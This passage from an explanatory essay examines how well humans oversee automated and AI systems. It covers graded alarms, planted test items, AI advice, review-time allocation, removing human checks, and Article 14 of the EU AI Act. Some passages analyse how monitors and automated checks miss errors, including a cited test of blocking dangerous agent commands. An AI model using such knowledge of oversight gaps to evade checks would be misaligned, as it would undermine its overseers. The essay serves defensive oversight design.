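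Displays of uncertainty have been less helpful to people judging AI answers to medical questions. One reason may be that the pilots could see whether the aircraft was recovering, which gave them a second chance to correct a mistake. Someone who accepts a wrong answer about a medicine may see no sign that it was wrong.

### Graded alarms

A graded alarm shows confidence more simply, for example with a red light for a probable fault and an amber light for a possible one. Wiczorek and Manzey explain in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* that operators could then act on red alarms at once and check only the amber ones, instead of ignoring doubtful alarms or checking them every time.

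Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, found no such benefit. In each of their two experiments, 12 student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target while watching a display of nearby aircraft. They had to report any aircraft that would come within three miles, with help from an alert that had either two or three levels.

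In the first experiment, the extra level did not make pilots more accurate at detecting conflicts, and their tracking error was about 7% higher with it. When tracking was difficult, they also responded to conflicts more slowly. In the second experiment, the researchers set the alert to give more false alarms and miss fewer conflicts, and the three-level alert made pilots less accurate when tracking was difficult.

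The alert's own record in the first experiment suggests why the third level did not help.

| Alert | Share of these aircraft that were in conflict |
|---|---|
| Two levels: alert | 78% |
| Two levels: silence | 29% |
| Three levels: red | 81% |
| Three levels: amber | 48% |
| Three levels: silence | 28% |

Slightly more than half of the aircraft were in conflict, so an amber alert left pilots about as uncertain as they would have been without one. A red alert was hardly more reliable than the ordinary alert, and silence was no more reassuring than it was with the ordinary system. Pilots had to interpret an extra signal that gave them very little information.

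The form of the alert mattered more than the number of levels. In the first experiment, pilots' detection sensitivity (d′) was 2.14 with spoken alerts and 1.37 with a coloured border, and the speech did not disturb their tracking. But in the second experiment, where false alarms were more common, speech gave almost no advantage and may have made tracking slightly worse.

Other research is more favourable to graded alarms. Wickens and Colcombe cite a 1988 experiment by Sorkin and colleagues in which a graded alarm helped people respond to alarms while they were also doing a difficult task. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk conclude from earlier studies that three-level alarms can make operators' decisions more accurate (*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*). The benefit probably depends on each level picking out cases that call for a different response.

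Instead of grading an alarm, designers can give people quick access to the evidence behind it. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment by Bustamante with an alarm that was right only 18% of the time. People who could look at the evidence were better at telling true alarms from false ones. But Manzey and colleagues' own experiments showed that people check less when they have too much other work.

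### Test items in live work

Airport screeners rarely see a real weapon, so software occasionally adds the image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener spots it, a message tells her that it was a test, and if she lets the bag through, she learns that she missed it. The method is known as threat image projection.

Test items provide a count of missed errors and prompt feedback, which ordinary work usually lacks. They also give people a reason to keep looking. A screener may never see a real bomb in her career, so without tests her careful searching could go unrewarded for years.

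They may do this partly by shifting her threshold. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, found that people missed a much larger share of targets when these appeared in 1% or 2% of images than when they appeared in half. Rarity made people less willing to report a target but did not reduce their ability to tell targets from non-targets. Several attempts to correct this failed, but short periods of retraining with common targets and full feedback worked. Afterwards, people kept a better threshold while targets were rare and feedback was absent.

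A screener who becomes more willing to report a bomb will also stop more harmless bags. This trade-off is acceptable if a search takes a few minutes and a missed bomb could kill hundreds of people. An employer who inserts errors into low-stakes work may lose more from the extra rejections than it gains from catching extra errors.

Fifty test items would take our reviewer about 25 minutes at 30 seconds each, and would nearly double the share of wrong outputs she sees, from 5% to 9.5%. To be useful, the test items have to resemble real errors. If they all contain the same kind of mistake, she may get better at finding test items but not other errors. The system must also remove the test items before anyone uses the output, so that any she accepts do no harm.

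### Asking for a judgement before showing advice

People who must give their own answer before seeing an AI's have to do at least some of the thinking themselves. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared several ways of encouraging people to think for themselves. The 199 participants had to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal by replacing an ingredient. Some chose a replacement first and could change it after seeing the AI's suggestion. Others had to wait for the suggestion or click to see it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation straight away.

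Users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who dislike a safeguard may switch it off, type anything to get past it or choose another product. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, so the users who most need them may benefit least.

Committing to an answer could also make people cling to it. Berger and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the AI usually rejected its advice even when it was right. Nobody compared them with people who saw the advice first, so many of them might have rejected it anyway. Still, the finding is a reason to measure how much good advice people reject with this design, as well as how much bad advice they accept.

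In a later approach, the AI predicts what a person would probably choose, instead of asking for their judgement first, and explains why its own choice is different. Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tested this with 628 people in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Compared with ordinary explanations, it improved people's ability to make such decisions on their own, without making their decisions with the AI less accurate. If the improvement lasts, it could help people catch errors long after the explanation. But the AI has to predict people's choices well enough for the comparison to be relevant.

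Time is the main obstacle to judging first for our reviewer. If she needs 20 of her 30 seconds to form her own opinion, she has 10 left to compare it with the AI's. She could instead judge first on a small share of the outputs. This would also let her employer measure how often the AI changes her mind for better or worse.

### Spending time where the errors are

The reviewer can do more with the same 500 minutes if she stops dividing them equally among the outputs. Suppose a cue, such as low confidence or an unfamiliar topic, flags 200 of the 1,000 outputs, and these contain 40 of the 50 errors. She can spend two minutes on each flagged output, which takes 400 minutes, and use the remaining 100 minutes to examine 50 unflagged outputs just as closely.

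If d′ again grows with the square root of time, spending four times as long on each output doubles hers from 1 to 2. The table assumes that she still rejects 5% of the good outputs she reads, that flagged errors are no harder to spot than others, and that she accepts everything she does not read.

| How she spends 500 minutes | Errors caught | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds on each of the 1,000 outputs | 13 | about 48 |
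| 2 minutes on each of the 200 flagged outputs and 50 others | 26 | about 10 |
| The same, but with the flags placed at random | 8 | about 12 |

A good cue lets her catch twice as many errors and reject far fewer good outputs without working longer or becoming more or less suspicious. She would do better to read everything quickly if the cue were useless. By the same calculation, the plan beats uniform review only if at least 19 of the 50 errors are among the flagged outputs, compared with the ten expected by chance.

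Some real cues are good enough, such as the AI's confidence scores in Bansal and colleagues' review tasks.

The sample of unflagged outputs adds very little to the number of errors caught. The 800 unflagged outputs contain ten errors, so a sample of 50 contains 0.6 errors on average, and on more than half of days it will contain none. She checks the sample to find out what the cue is missing, and catches about 26 errors a day rather than the 29 she would catch if she spent those 100 minutes on flagged outputs.

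That information matters because a cue can get worse without anyone noticing. Suppose the AI starts making a new kind of mistake, and the cue now flags only 25 of the 50 errors. The reviewer will find about 16 errors among the flagged outputs instead of 26. Without a sample, her manager might conclude that the AI had improved.

One day's sample is too small to correct that impression. Over 20 working days, however, she will examine 1,000 unflagged outputs and should find about eight errors if the cue still works as before, or about 20 if it has deteriorated. Both counts understate the actual number of errors in the sample, because at two minutes per output she misses about a third of the errors she reads. Checking the sampled outputs more thoroughly would give a better estimate.

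People can become complacent about the cue too. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in most samples has reason to start skimming them, much as some mammogram readers seem to have been reassured when there was no mark. Her employer could mix the sampled outputs with the flagged ones, unlabeled, so she can't tell which to skim.

Conklin and colleagues apply similar ideas to a submarine's cyber-defence display. Their proposed system could handle an alert alone, prompt the operator to check one step of the AI's reasoning, request a full review, or pass the case to experts on shore. It would estimate how busy the crew was from information such as the submarine's depth and the number of nearby vessels, so nobody would need to wear sensors. The system would also have to record every alert it handled alone and make operators review some of them periodically.

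The system would normally reduce the demands on a busy crew, but it would pass on more alerts while communication links were open, because an attack is more likely then. If workload were its only cue, it could hide alerts during an attack.

### Removing the human check

Sometimes nobody can perform the check well, however the time is divided, because people may see too many cases, have too little information, or be worse at spotting errors than the machine they supervise. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Effects of trust, self-confidence, and feedback on the use of decision automation*, note that operators often rely too little on an alarm system, so the person and the alarm together are worse at telling real problems from normal conditions than the alarm alone. They suggest that overconfidence may be one cause and that feedback may help, so an employer should try feedback before giving up on the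 check.

The case for removing human reviewers is stronger if they miss most errors in a realistic test, even with enough time and the right information. A high approval rate is not a good enough reason. Keeping reviewers who miss most errors takes up their time and may give their colleagues a false sense of security, because people have less reason to examine work they believe someone else has examined.

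Removing a poor check still lets through the errors it caught. In Anthropic's test, people refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check blocked 89%. If people also refused 13.6% of those that got past the automated check, the share getting through would fall from 11% to

0.11 × (1 − 0.136) ≈ 9.5%

The human check would add only about 1.5 percentage points of protection, and perhaps less, because the commands that the automated check misses may also be harder for people to recognise. Users would have to read every request to get that protection, which is worthwhile only if one of those commands could do a lot of damage.

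Whatever replaces the person should limit the damage from errors as well as look for them. An agent without permission to delete the company's database cannot delete it, even if nobody is paying attention. Backups, and delays before permanent changes, give people a chance to recover from a mistake. The automated check needs regular tests on cases with known answers, and should not share the weaknesses of the system it checks.

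People could still examine samples of what the system handled alone, investigate failures and decide when to switch the system off. Someone needs the authority and time to act on problems found in the samples. People who might have to take over also need practice at the task, since their skills may fade once the machine does it every day. If a mistake would be irreversible and neither people nor machines can catch it reliably, it would be safer not to automate that step.

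### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will limit how far some organisations can remove human supervision. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that help employers choose job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It does not generally require a person to approve every output.

The article names automation bias. Providers must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables its overseers to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. These requirements apply as far as they are appropriate and proportionate. The article does not name the opposite failure, ignoring correct output.

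Article 14 was due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law postponed this shortly beforehand, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

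The evidence on instructions suggests that making overseers aware of automation bias will achieve only part of what the article aims for. In Skitka's second experiment, a briefing on automation bias reduced commission errors but not omissions. An overseer who has read a warning may therefore question a few more wrong recommendations, but is unlikely to notice more of the problems the system fails to flag.

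For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage to a database, the article also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions. This may work better than the pairs in Skitka's experiment, because people who check separately are less likely to leave the work to each other. If both see the system's proposed match first, though, it could still mislead them in the same way.

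The general duty to make oversight effective gives regulators a reason to ask for more than a warning about automation bias. A provider could show how many planted errors typical overseers catch in the time they will have, and how much correct output they reject. Those results would be much better evidence than a record that everyone had completed a course on the subject.
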